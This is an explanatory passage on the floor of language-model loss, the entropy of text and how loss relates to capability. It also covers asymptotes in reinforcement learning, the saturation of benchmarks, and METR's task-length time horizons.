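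Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested 77 publicly released checkpoints, which are saved copies of trained models, on web text collected in August 2026. They chose recent text to reduce the chance that the models had trained on it. They used 96 passages of up to about 1,000 tokens, with the first 64 tokens of each serving only as context. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base had the lowest loss, at 0.334 nats per byte, followed by Kimi-K2-Base at 0.340.

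Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated the floor using 28 groups of similar models from five families. Pooling the predictions of several models cancels some of the errors that the models don't share, so they split each group's average loss into three parts: the floor, the errors that pooling removes, and the errors that remain. They let both kinds of error shrink with model size at a different rate in each family, but required all the families to have the same floor. The best fit put the floor at 0.317 nats per byte, and values between 0.260 and 0.352 fitted almost as well. They then lowered the top of this range to 0.334, because DeepSeek's model had already achieved that loss and the floor can't be higher than a loss a model has reached.

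With the working floor of 0.317, about 5% of the DeepSeek model's loss is reducible. With the lowest plausible floor, 22% is reducible, and with the highest, none is. So the evidence does not settle whether the best public models have almost reached the floor for this kind of text or still have over a fifth of their loss to remove. (A small gap in loss need not mean a small gap in ability.)

Even this range does not account for error from differences between training runs or from the choice of passages. The fitted formula also has no separate term for the amount of training text. Pythia, one of the five model families, used 300 billion tokens at every model size, so some loss due to limited training text could be counted as part of the floor, making the estimate too high. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call uncertainty about the floor the most important limitation of their results.

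The irreducible loss also depends on the kind of text. The same method gives an estimate of 0.385 nats per byte for web text from 2019. The model GLM-4.5-Base had a measured loss of 0.417 on the 2019 text and 0.353 on the 2026 text, so the newer sample was easier for it to predict.

The same researchers ran a separate study of small models that read text one byte at a time, with at most 512 bytes of context. Its working floor is 0.593 bits per byte, and the best model measured under those conditions, Kimi-K2-Base, had a loss of 0.638. The floor of 0.317 for the August 2026 text is equivalent to 0.458 bits per byte. The separate study's higher floor may be due to its shorter context, its heavy use of educational web pages, or both.

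| Text | Published estimate | In bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| English, with 100 letters of context (Shannon, 1951) | 0.6 to 1.3 bits per letter | 0.6 to 1.3 |
| Chinchilla's training text, original fit (2022) | 1.69 nats per token | about 0.61 |
| Chinchilla's training text, refit (2024) | 1.82 nats per token | about 0.66 |
| Web text from August 2026 | 0.317 nats per byte (0.260 to 0.334) | 0.458 (0.375 to 0.481) |
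| Web text from 2019 | 0.385 nats per byte (0.320 to 0.417) | 0.555 (0.461 to 0.602) |
| 512-byte-context study (2026) | 0.593 bits per byte | 0.593 |

The Chinchilla conversions assume four bytes per token. Shannon's alphabet had 26 letters and a space, so his figures are not strictly comparable with the others.

### More context lowers the floor

The entropy of text, H(Y|X), depends on how much of the text X includes. Someone who has read a whole detective novel can predict the name on the last page better than someone who has read only the last paragraph. Even if models approached the true probabilities, E would be the entropy of text given only the context those models could use.

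Shannon thought that the entropy per letter stopped falling after about 100 letters of context. Scheibner and colleagues tested this with four language models of up to 8 billion parameters. On ordinary web text, the loss was still falling slowly at about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off. Poems were harder to predict, and their loss seemed to reach a plateau. The web results are consistent with an old conjecture that the entropy per character would fall to zero with unlimited context, although the fall is much slower than data from short contexts had suggested. Zero entropy per character would mean that the total uncertainty about a text grows more slowly than its length, not that a book could be predicted from its first page.

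In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) measured how fast the entropy of the next token falls as context grows. They assumed that, with n tokens of context, the entropy exceeds its eventual limit by an amount proportional to n^−γ. They found γ = 0.325 for a collection of simple computer-written stories and 0.265 for Wikipedia. At those rates, halving the excess takes about 8 times as much context for the stories and 14 times for Wikipedia. They estimated γ from the early part of the curve, where the models' losses had nearly settled, so the estimates don't establish what the limit is. Their curves for different context lengths line up well even when they treat the limit as zero.

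Cagnetta and colleagues also theorize that loss falls with more training data mainly because the model learns to use words from further back in the text. Words that are far apart are only weakly related, and a model needs a lot of training text to distinguish such a weak relationship from chance. Estimating E from models trained on little data therefore requires extrapolating over relationships that those models have not yet learned to use.

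The slow decline has several explanations. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) attributes it to a reader becoming less uncertain about the grammar that produced a particular text as they read more of it. But *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) warns that estimates of entropy converge extremely slowly. It is therefore unclear whether the observed pattern would continue in much longer texts.

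Relevant information from outside the text, such as satellite images for a weather report, can also lower the irreducible loss. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* notes that adding parameters and training data can't lower it.

### A different formula can give a floor of zero

Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, trained 117 models with 0.2 to 3.8 billion parameters on 2 to 128 billion tokens of computer code. They fitted the Chinchilla equation and the Farseer law to the same losses. The Chinchilla equation gave an irreducible loss of 0.219, while the Farseer law gave zero.

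Instead of a constant, the Farseer law has a term that depends only on the number of parameters and keeps shrinking as that number grows. With the values that Luo and colleagues found, this term is about 0.23 for a model with 1 billion parameters, 0.06 for one with 100 billion and 0.01 for one with a trillion. The law also allows the rate of learning from extra data to vary with model size, whereas the Chinchilla equation keeps that rate fixed.

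The Farseer law fitted the 117 runs slightly better than the Chinchilla equation, with an average error of 0.82% against 1.03%. Its advantage was clearer on three further models that Luo and colleagues trained with more computing power. For the best of these, Farseer's predicted loss was off by about 0.1%, while Chinchilla's was 3.4% too high. The Chinchilla equation overestimated the loss of the other two models, so its floor for code may also be too high.

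Luo and colleagues go too far in suggesting that there may be no theoretical limit to the improvement, since a loss of exactly zero would mean that a model could predict every name and comment a programmer was about to type. The largest model in their main set of runs had 3.8 billion parameters, and the Farseer curve only gets close to zero at hundreds of times that size. Their result does show that two equations can fit the same measurements to within about 1% even when one implies a floor and the other doesn't.

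### Training methods and data change the asymptote

Where a loss curve flattens also depends on how researchers train the models. In *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues limited the training text to 200 million tokens and asked how low the loss could go with unlimited computing power. With standard methods, the best loss was 3.75 nats per token, because models that were too large or saw the text too many times began to overfit, meaning they got worse at predicting new text. A much stronger penalty on large parameter values prevented this, and the loss then fell smoothly with model size towards 3.43.

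Pooling the predictions of more and more separately trained models, each with 300 million parameters, lowered the asymptote to 3.34. Increasing both the number of models and their size lowered it to 3.17. All of these figures are for the same 200 million tokens, so someone who had seen only the curve with an asymptote of 3.43 might have mistaken that value for a limit on what any learner could get from the text.

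These asymptotes still include the loss caused by having so little training text. When Kim and colleagues repeated the work with up to 1.6 billion tokens and also extrapolated to infinite data, the floors for the different methods were close, between 1.89 and 1.96. This is some evidence for a common floor, which one would expect if every method eventually reached the entropy of the text. However, each estimate comes from only four amounts of data, the largest of which is tiny by the standards of modern language models.

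*LLMs on the Line* (2025) fits a separate irreducible loss for each combination of training and test data, because training on more text of a different kind doesn't bring a model's loss down to the entropy of the test text. In the few cases where the available models don't allow a fit, it uses the lowest measured loss as the irreducible loss, which assumes that the best model has no reducible loss left.

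## What a floor on loss says about capability

Language models' losses seem to have a floor, and the best public models may already be close to it. This doesn't show that their abilities have a ceiling, or that they are close to one. That would follow only if predicting text well were the same as being capable, all the uncertainty left in text mattered for doing tasks well, a small further drop in loss could bring only a small gain in ability, and developers trained models only to predict text. None of these assumptions holds in general.

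### People predict text worse than small models do

If loss measured general ability, a model that predicted text as well as a person would be about as capable as a person. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people read random passages of web text and guess each next token. Over 18,530 guesses, the participants were right 29% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, was right 56% of the time on the same text. Even a model with 125 million parameters, tiny by today's standards, beat every participant.

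Practice didn't help much. Seven players made more than 500 guesses each, which took roughly five hours, and still scored between 26% and 32%. Some of the gap between people and models may come from tokens that are fragments of words, which are awkward for people to guess. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only whole-word tokens, the gap shrank considerably. They couldn't tell whether it shrank because whole words are easier for people or because the filter removed many rare names, which models predict better than people do.

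Models are trained to give good probabilities. This skill is harder to test in people, because nobody can quickly assign a probability to each of 50,000 tokens. In a second game, 54 players saw a passage and two possible next tokens, one real and one generated by the small model GPT-2. They rated how likely each was to be the real one, from 1% to 99%, and the researchers used the answers to estimate human loss. People again did worse than GPT-2. This is weaker evidence than the first game's result, because it rests on only 120 passages, some players found the scoring confusing, and people who predict well may still be bad at stating probabilities.

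Yet people wrote much more coherent text than GPT-2 did. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones. Weighing them takes a lot of knowledge that does little to improve writing, such as how often each surname appears on the web. Models therefore became better than people at predicting text well before they could write as well, so how close a model's loss is to the floor doesn't show how its other abilities compare with ours.

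### Predicting a text can demand more than writing it

A perfect predictor of human text would need abilities that the writers lacked. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, describes a list in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes. One line might read "2021027, 1009, 2003". The writer only had to multiply, but a reader who sees the product first has to factor it to predict the rest. With primes of many hundreds of digits, multiplying is still easy, while no known method can factor the product in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer.

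Similarly, researchers fill in the results table of a scientific paper by running an experiment and copying down the numbers, but someone predicting the table has to work out what the experiment would show. Yudkowsky also points out that people may spend hours polishing a passage that a model has to predict one token at a time, with only a fixed amount of computation for each.

If a line of text gives the product of two long primes and then the primes themselves, smaller first, the product determines the rest of the line, so the rest has zero entropy. The primes are hard to predict only because the calculation is too large, as with the best move in chess. A table of results in a paper may depend on things that no reader of the introduction could know, so some of its entropy may remain however much the reader calculates. A loss curve that flattens out would look much the same on either kind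 of text.

Yudkowsky also imagines a mind that hears someone making up nonsense words and assigns a 20% chance to the exact word that comes next. One reader's reply to *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* distinguishes systematic errors from random ones. A predictor can often anticipate systematic errors by imitating the process that causes them, while random errors are like lottery numbers. Greater intelligence would help only with the systematic errors.

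Other commenters objected to Yudkowsky's claim that predicting text is harder than being a human. They argued that a task's difficulty depends on how well it has to be done, and that predicting text moderately well is clearly easier than living a human life. That seems right, but it doesn't affect the narrower point that training on text continues to reward improvement after a model has passed human ability. That point leaves open whether training actually produces abilities beyond the human level.

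Low loss also doesn't guarantee good performance. Suppose a model has learned the exact probability of every move in chess games between beginners. Its loss on those games can't fall any further. But when it continues one of them by drawing moves from those probabilities, it blunders as often as the beginners do, so its play could still improve a great deal.

### Much of the uncertainty in text doesn't affect success

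A programmer might name a counter "i", "n", "count" or "total", and the program works equally well with any of them. If all four are equally likely, the choice adds 2 bits to the program's entropy. Much of the entropy of text comes from choices like this between different wordings of the same thing.

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, by Subhabrata Majumdar, tries to measure how much of a task's output the input determines. Let X be the prompt and Y a reference answer, such as the answer a particular person gave. Majumdar defines the reliability ceiling as

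R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y),

which is the share of the uncertainty about the reference answer that the prompt removes. It is 1 if the prompt determines the answer completely and 0 if the prompt says nothing about it.

The remaining share, 1 − R*, has two parts. The resolvable gap comes from information that exists but is missing from the prompt, such as the rest of a company's code. The subjective gap comes from matters with no settled answer, such as taste. Suppose someone asks for a restaurant recommendation, and their eventual choice is equally likely to be any of eight restaurants, which is 3 bits of uncertainty. If they mention in the request that they are vegetarian, that might leave four restaurants. Their budget, which they leave out, might narrow the four to two, and a passing whim decides between those. Each step accounts for 1 bit, so R*, the resolvable gap and the subjective gap are each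 one third. Adding the budget to the prompt would raise R* to two thirds.

Majumdar proves that extra context can raise the ceiling by at most the resolvable gap. Deciding which gap a given uncertainty belongs to is difficult. Majumdar counts a user's style preferences as resolvable and aesthetic judgments as subjective, but a model that had worked with the same editor for years might predict many of that editor's judgments.

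The main theorem is that for a model's output Ŷ,

I(Ŷ;Y) / H(Y) ≤ R*.

This follows from the data processing inequality and holds for models of any size or design that learn about the particular answer only through the prompt. Majumdar calls the left-hand side the model's reliability and concludes that no model can be more reliable than R*. But the left-hand side measures how much the output reveals about the reference answer, which can differ greatly from how often the output is right.

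If the prompt is always "Name a prime number below 100" and the reference answer is one of the 25 such primes, chosen at random, the prompt gives no information about which one, so R* is 0. A model that always answers "7" has a reliability of 0 by this definition, even though it is right every time. Conversely, a model that answers every yes-or-no question wrongly has a reliability of 1, because reversing its answers gives the correct ones. The theorem is correct, but it doesn't limit the success rate.

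A different result in the same paper does limit it. Let N be the largest number of possible reference answers that any single output could match well enough to count as correct. Let L be the length of the answer in tokens and V the number of tokens in the vocabulary. A step in the proof shows that

failure rate ≥ (H(Y|X) − log₂(2N)) / (L log₂ V).

Suppose a model has to guess a random ten-digit number. H(Y|X) is 33.2 bits, and only one answer is acceptable, so N is 1 and the model must fail at least 97% of the time. If any ten-digit number is acceptable, N is ten billion and the formula gives no limit, even though the entropy of the reference answer is the same. Entropy limits success only when it exceeds the variation the task allows among acceptable answers. Majumdar states a somewhat weaker version of this limit and notes that it is trivial when the answer is nearly determined.

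A model could write correct programs every time while its loss on human code stayed well above zero. Many programs meet the same specification, so a model predicting one programmer's exact tokens has some irreducible loss. Majumdar gives code a reliability ceiling of 1, but only when the specification is complete and all programs that behave the same way count as a single answer. Counting them this way removes the uncertainty about names and layout.

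Even a ceiling of 1 may be unreachable, as Majumdar acknowledges, because the answer may be too hard to compute, like the long primes.

Some of the entropy in text limits what an agent can achieve. A newspaper's report of a lottery draw is uncertain in both its numbers and its wording, but only predicting the numbers would help someone buy a winning ticket. The loss adds both kinds of uncertainty together, so an estimate of its floor doesn't show how much of the remaining uncertainty would limit an agent.

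### Small differences in loss can hide large differences in ability

The chance of a fatal mistake grows with the length of the work. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of making a fatal mistake at each token, where a competent person would make none. It will complete a 1,000-token answer without a fatal mistake 37% of the time. If the chance falls to 0.01%, the success rate rises to 90%. But the improvement reduces the model's average loss by only about 0.0009 nats, which would be hard to notice in a loss of around 2 nats per token.

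Majumdar proves a general version of this, in which the chance that an answer is acceptable falls at least exponentially with the answer's length. The proof assumes that later tokens can never repair an earlier mistake. A model that tests its program and fixes the bugs can do much better.

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) proposed a method, now known as the Direct Approach, for translating loss into a more meaningful quantity. It uses the fact that the reducible loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities of text and the model's. They imagine a judge who reads a text token by token to find out whether a person or a model wrote it, and ask how much text the judge needs.

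An ideal judge knows the true probabilities and the model's. Starting from even odds, the judge multiplies the odds that a person wrote the text by the ratio of the true probability to the model's at each token. If a person did write it, the logarithm of these odds rises on average by the reducible loss per token. Reaching 90% confidence then takes about

1.76 / (reducible loss in nats)

tokens on average. The two fits of the Chinchilla equation put Chinchilla's reducible loss at 0.23 and 0.16 nats, so the judge would need about 8 or 11 tokens. (If the model wrote the text, the answer depends on the divergence in the opposite direction, which the loss doesn't measure.)

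Human judges need much more text than an ideal judge, because they miss most of the evidence. Barnett and Besiroglu represent this with a slowdown factor, which they guessed was probably between about 10 and 290. With a factor of 50, a person would need about 400 to 550 tokens to recognise Chinchilla's writing. They proposed experiments to measure the factor, which is one of the least certain parts of the method.

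The amount of text the judge needs is inversely proportional to the reducible loss. With the refitted equation, cutting Chinchilla's reducible loss from 0.16 to 0.016 nats would lower its total loss by only 7%, from 1.98 to about 1.84, but the judge would need ten times as much text. As the reducible loss approaches zero, the amount of text grows without limit, so an ability can keep increasing indefinitely even though loss has a floor.

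Each further step requires much more computation, though. According to the refitted equation, making a model's text pass for human over ten times the length would take about 400,000 times as much computing power, assuming the best split between model size and training text. Returns therefore diminish sharply for anyone who makes models larger without changing the methods.

Barnett and Besiroglu use these lengths to infer ability by assuming that a model indistinguishable from a competent person must also be competent. If a grandmaster needed 250 moves to tell a chess program from another grandmaster, which is longer than almost any game, the program would have to play about as well as a grandmaster. But a program can be competent and still easy to tell from a person, as when it plays Go superbly in a style anyone would recognise as a machine's. The method therefore gives an upper limit on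 how much training a task requires. The method is also of little use for tasks that depend on new facts, because a model that doesn't know what an experiment would show could still write a table of results that no judge could tell from a real one.

One objection is that E reflects a particular model design, training method and collection of text rather than the entropy of language. Barnett and Besiroglu accept that the Chinchilla equation applies only to the models and data it was fitted to. They reply that E should match the entropy of the text if the family of models is flexible enough, though limits such as a short context may prevent this. They add that better estimates can replace Chinchilla's.

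Suppose the loss floor, E, were 0.1 nats per token above the true entropy of text. However large the model grew, its probabilities would still be wrong by at least 0.1 nats per token, and an ideal judge would need at most about 18 tokens on average to recognise human text as human. This design would therefore have a ceiling on how long its text could pass for human, but a model with a longer context or a better architecture could exceed it.

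### Training models to succeed at tasks

After training a model to predict text, developers now usually train it further by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a checker scores each attempt, and the training makes successful attempts more likely. Uncertainty that doesn't affect the score doesn't affect this reward. In the earlier example, a sentence continues with "tea" 70% of the time and "coffee" 30%. A model that always wrote "tea" would have an infinite loss, because it gives "coffee" zero probability, but it would earn the full reward if the checker accepted either drink.

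Success rates in reinforcement learning can also level off. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) studying how. They trained models on mathematics problems, tested them on 1,000 problems held back from training, and fitted the curve

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

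R is the share of attempts that succeed, C is the computing power used and R₀ is the starting success rate. C_mid is the computing power that produces half the total gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. A is the asymptote, the success rate the curve approaches with unlimited computing power.

The curve predicted later results well. In their longest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and it closely matched the results up to 100,000. But A is a limit only for a given model, training method and set of problems. These are the asymptotes they found after changing one part of their standard method:

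| Training run | Fitted asymptote (A) |
|---|---|
| Standard method, 8 billion parameters | 61.0% |
| Longer outputs, up to about 32,000 tokens | 64.5% |
| Larger batches of attempts for each update | 64.5% |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 71.0% |

Three repeated runs suggested a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. The runs with longer outputs and larger batches improved more slowly at first. The standard run made half its gain within about 2,500 GPU-hours, while the run with longer outputs needed about 11,300. The run with longer outputs had the higher asymptote, but someone who compared the two early on would have chosen the standard run.

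A rounding error had an even larger effect. It caused the software that generated the attempts and the software that updated the model to calculate slightly different probabilities for the same tokens. In an early version of the method, using more precise numbers in the model's last layer raised the asymptote from 52% to 61%. Before this fix, 52% could easily have looked like the limit of what the model could learn.

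Unpredictability sets none of these asymptotes. A well-posed mathematics problem determines its answer, so the model had all the information it needed, except where the questions or answer key contained mistakes. Under the standard method, 39% of attempts would still fail because of the model, its training and the limit on the length of its reasoning.

The choice of curve matters here too. Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, and it predicted an eventual success rate of 100%. Their own curve predicted 64.5%. When they left out more of the early results, the power law's prediction fell to 74%, while their curve's prediction didn't change. The actual results were levelling off near 65%, so their curve was clearly better for this run. However, they considered only asymptotes between 45% and 80% when fitting it, so it could not have predicted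 a limit near 100%.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared a curve that levels off with one that rises by the same amount each time computing power doubles. The second curve must eventually fail, because a success rate can't exceed 100%. They trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics and another on mathematics and code. Over the first 200 training steps, the two curves were often almost indistinguishable. When training continued to step 350, at nearly twice the computing power, the success rate of the mathematics-only model kept rising more like the curve without a limit, while the other model's began to level off. The paper also proves that, under simplifying assumptions, both curves closely approximate the same learning process over a limited range. A levelling curve that fits well over such a range is therefore weak evidence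 that a limit exists.

A real asymptote in the success rate of single attempts need not limit what a model can do with many attempts. Cheng and colleagues also measured how many problems a model solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. Reinforcement learning often raised the success rate of single attempts but lowered this number, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a planning task the original model rarely solved, training on mathematics raised the success rate of single attempts from 3.8% to 9.9% and the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%.

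Their explanation is that training changes how often a model uses each strategy. If a rare strategy solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, 1,024 attempts will solve it about 64% of the time. Training that raises the strategy's success rate to 1% makes solving the problem almost certain, and training that eliminates the strategy makes solving it impossible. The trained model used fewer strategies per problem, an average of 2.66 compared with 3.24 before, but 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that hadn't appeared in 16 attempts by the original model. Those strategies may have been new, or too rare to appear in so few attempts. When correct answers can be identified, for example by running tests on a program, one success in the 1,024 attempts is enough.

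## Why benchmark scores level off

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare AI systems. Scores on a typical benchmark start low, climb quickly and then flatten, with the best systems bunched within a point or two of each other. This benchmark saturation can look like direct evidence of a ceiling on useful intelligence. But at least five things can flatten a score, and only the last one in this table is environmental entropy:

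| Cause | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| The scale ends at 100% | Top scores bunch just under 100%, while the same systems still differ on harder tests |
| Some answers in the key are wrong | Top scores bunch below 100%, and strong systems lose marks for giving the same answers as each other |
| Some questions are ambiguous or matters of taste | Strong systems and human experts split between the same few answers, and clearer wording brings them together |
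| Present systems share a weakness | People, or systems of a new design, score higher |
| The outcome is unpredictable | People and systems of every design level off at the same point, and only new observations raise it |

If every system scores about 70% on a test and no person has done better, the cause could be a shared weakness or real unpredictability, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which. Nobody can foresee mistakes in the answer key either, but that uncertainty comes from the test rather than its subject. If the key to a medical test lists the wrong diagnosis, a doctor who gives the right one is marked wrong but can still cure a patient with that condition.

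### Mistakes in the answer key

If 6% of the answers in a test's key are wrong, a perfect solver that never matches one of those wrong answers scores 94%. A model that scores 93%, also without matching any wrong answers, gets 98.9% of the correctly keyed questions right. If it improved to 99.9% on those questions, it would make less than a tenth as many mistakes, but its score would rise only to 93.9%. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone moves a score of 93% by about 0.8 points either way, so the test could barely detect the improvement.

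A score above 94% on this test would be a bad sign, because the model would have to match some of the errors in the answer key. Either the key was in its training data or it made the same mistakes as the people who wrote the key.

Some benchmarks do have error rates this large or larger. Gema and colleagues estimated in 2024 that about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, contained errors. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse checked the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test designed to be extremely hard for AI, and concluded that published research contradicted about 29% of the official answers.

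In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 text-based benchmarks and found documented flaws in 40. These flaws include wrong answers, ambiguous questions and test questions that had leaked into training data, so not all 40 benchmarks necessarily have wrong answers. One of their examples is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming tasks, where some of the automatic checks reject programs that work. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that models often failed and reported in 2026 that at least 59% had flawed checks, which is at least about 16% of the whole benchmark.

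Hard tests are especially likely to have errors in their answer keys because of how people make them. Suppose a team writes 1,000 questions, and the key is wrong for 20 of them. The team then keeps only the questions that a strong model fails. If the model answers 90% of the 980 sound questions correctly, 98 of them stay in the test. All 20 faulty questions stay too, because the model's correct answers don't match the key. The share of faulty questions rises from 2% to 17%, and a perfect solver would score only 83%.

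### An index of saturation

Akhtar and colleagues wanted a measure of saturation that anyone could calculate from a published table of scores. They take the best score s₁, the fifth-best score s₅ and the number of questions n, and estimate how large a gap chance could produce:

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n].

The saturation index is then

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE.

A benchmark's saturation is 1 when its five best systems have identical scores and falls towards 0 as the gap between them grows. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high at 0.7 or above and very high at 0.9 or above. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation.

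The count of saturated benchmarks depends heavily on how the formula treats n, the number of questions. The usual practice is to divide by n, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by √n so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate the results. Suppose the best system scores 93% on 10,000 questions and the fifth-best scores 91%. The index is 0.76, which counts as high saturation, even though the gap is more than five times the ordinary standard error and the first system is almost certainly better on questions of this kind. When Akhtar and colleagues divided by n instead, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, out of five. The order of the benchmarks hardly changed, so the index is better for ranking benchmarks than for deciding how many have saturated.

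The index can also be high when the scores are low. If the best system scored 43% on the same 10,000 questions and the fifth-best 41%, the index would be 0.92, higher than for the systems above 90%. Akhtar and colleagues call bunching well below a test's ceiling "stagnation", and they expect that a new kind of model could end it. But the formula can't separate stagnation from saturation, because nobody knows the true ceiling and the researchers use the best score so far in its place.

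The best predictors of the index were a benchmark's age and its number of questions. Among benchmarks released in the previous two years, 43% were highly saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, although a difference this small could be due to chance. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, partly because the index's formula includes the number of questions. Keeping the questions secret made no clear difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had secret questions. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. A subject's unpredictability wouldn't depend on how old a test is or how many questions it has, so these results suggest that much saturation comes from the tests and how developers use them.

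### Mathematics tops out near 100% and writing doesn't

If unpredictability limits scores, plateaus should be lower for tasks where the question leaves more of the answer open. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* tests this by applying the saturation index to code, mathematics, question answering and writing. Majumdar took the figures for the first three from Akhtar and colleagues and added seven writing benchmarks.

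The highly saturated mathematics benchmarks all had top scores close to 100%. Six of the seven writing benchmarks were highly saturated, and most had top scores well below the maximum. Among the question-answering benchmarks, Natural Questions and QuAC, whose questions are often ambiguous, were highly saturated at scores far from perfect, while some with simpler questions had higher scores and less saturation. Majumdar takes the low plateaus in writing as a sign that success depends on matters of taste that no prompt could settle.

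The mathematics result is the easier one to interpret. A correct answer to a well-posed problem can be checked exactly, and systems kept improving until they reached the maximum score. Those plateaus reflect the tests' upper limit and don't suggest any limit on mathematical ability.

The writing result is much weaker evidence, because a writing score depends on the judge as well as the writer. On this kind of benchmark, a person or another language model typically rates each piece. If the judge never gives more than 8 out of 10, no system can score above 80%, however well it writes. A judge who can't tell good writing from excellent writing will also give the best systems nearly equal scores. (One of the seven, Spiral-Bench, mainly tests whether a chatbot encourages a user's delusions, which is hardly a test of writing.)

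The index can also exaggerate saturation when scores are ratings. Its formula treats each answer as either right or wrong, which gives scores the largest possible variation for a given average. Suppose a judge rates 100 stories from each system, and the best system averages 8.5 out of 10 while the fifth-best averages 8.0. The index is 0.92, which counts as very high saturation. But if each system's ratings typically vary by only one point from story to story, the gap between the two averages is about 3.5 standard errors and is probably real. Akhtar and colleagues warn that scores from judges need a different estimate of uncertainty.

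Majumdar's reliability ceiling limits how much an output can reveal about one reference answer. It doesn't limit ratings like these, because a judge can give top marks to many different stories. Differences in taste can still limit these ratings. If half of all readers want a happy ending and half want a sad one, a writer who doesn't know who will read the story can fully please only half of them. This limit disappears if the writer knows which ending the reader wants.

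### A fixed test flattens even if ability doesn't

A score that can't exceed 100% has to stop rising eventually, whatever happens to the ability behind it. Suppose a system's ability a rises by one unit every year without end, and its chance of answering a question of difficulty d is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d)).

The system scores about 5% on a test three years before its ability matches the test's difficulty, 50% when they match, and 95% three years later. Its score rises by 24 points in the fastest year but only 3 in the fourth year after they match, although its ability grows by the same amount in both years. If ability were accelerating, the score would rise faster but still level off near 100%.

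The way researchers choose tests makes this S-shape almost universal. A test can't distinguish between systems if they all pass it or all fail it completely. Test makers therefore aim for questions that are hard but not impossible, and they write a new test when the old one saturates. A chart of many benchmarks will show one S-curve after another whether AI progress is slowing, steady or accelerating.

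The same objection applies to people who treat a steep climb on one benchmark as proof that progress is accelerating. It also applies to Akhtar and colleagues' comparison of old and new benchmarks. They included only benchmarks with reasonably current scores, so they may have left out old tests that developers abandoned because they had saturated.

The objection doesn't explain a plateau far below 100%, since steady growth in ability should raise a score past 60% as easily as past 40%. Wrong answer keys, ambiguous questions, shared weaknesses and unpredictability could each still cause such a plateau. Forecasting contests are a better place to look for unpredictability, because their questions are about future events and the answers are scored against what happens.

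To track progress beyond the maximum score on any single test, the research group Epoch AI examined four measures of capability, including an index that puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. It found that progress had clearly accelerated, apparently around when reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived in 2024. Few benchmarks cover a wide enough range of models for this analysis, and those that do lean towards programming and mathematics, so Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have accelerated as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

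### Measuring ability by the length of a task

Measuring the length of the tasks a system can complete also avoids a built-in maximum, since a task can always be longer. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced such a measure, called the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, by Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025). A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that it completes with a 50% success rate.

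METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI system on each task six times and fits a curve of the form

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the human time, P(t) is the system's chance of success and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is h, because the chance of success is 50% when t equals h. It doesn't measure how long the system works, and AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

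A model can have a 50% success rate because it consistently solves some tasks and consistently fails others. GPT-5, for example, had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded on every attempt at about a third, failed every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt were a coin toss, it would succeed six times out of six on fewer than 2% of tasks. Most of its failures therefore came from things it couldn't do rather than from unpredictability in the tasks.

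Kwa and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 model had a horizon of around 110 minutes, and that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months in the years up to 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours by November 2026, on a new set of harder tasks. They estimated that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, up from a little over threefold at the earlier rate. AI performance on these tasks has so far not levelled off, either just above the human level or at any other point.

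### Why long horizons are hard to measure

Tasks can be arbitrarily long, but any actual set of tasks has a longest one. METR (2026) noted that most of the tasks behind its original measurements took people eight hours or less, and that it needed to build longer ones. When few tasks are longer than a system's horizon, there is little data to show where its success rate falls to 50%. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. By May 2026, METR was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable with the tasks it then had.

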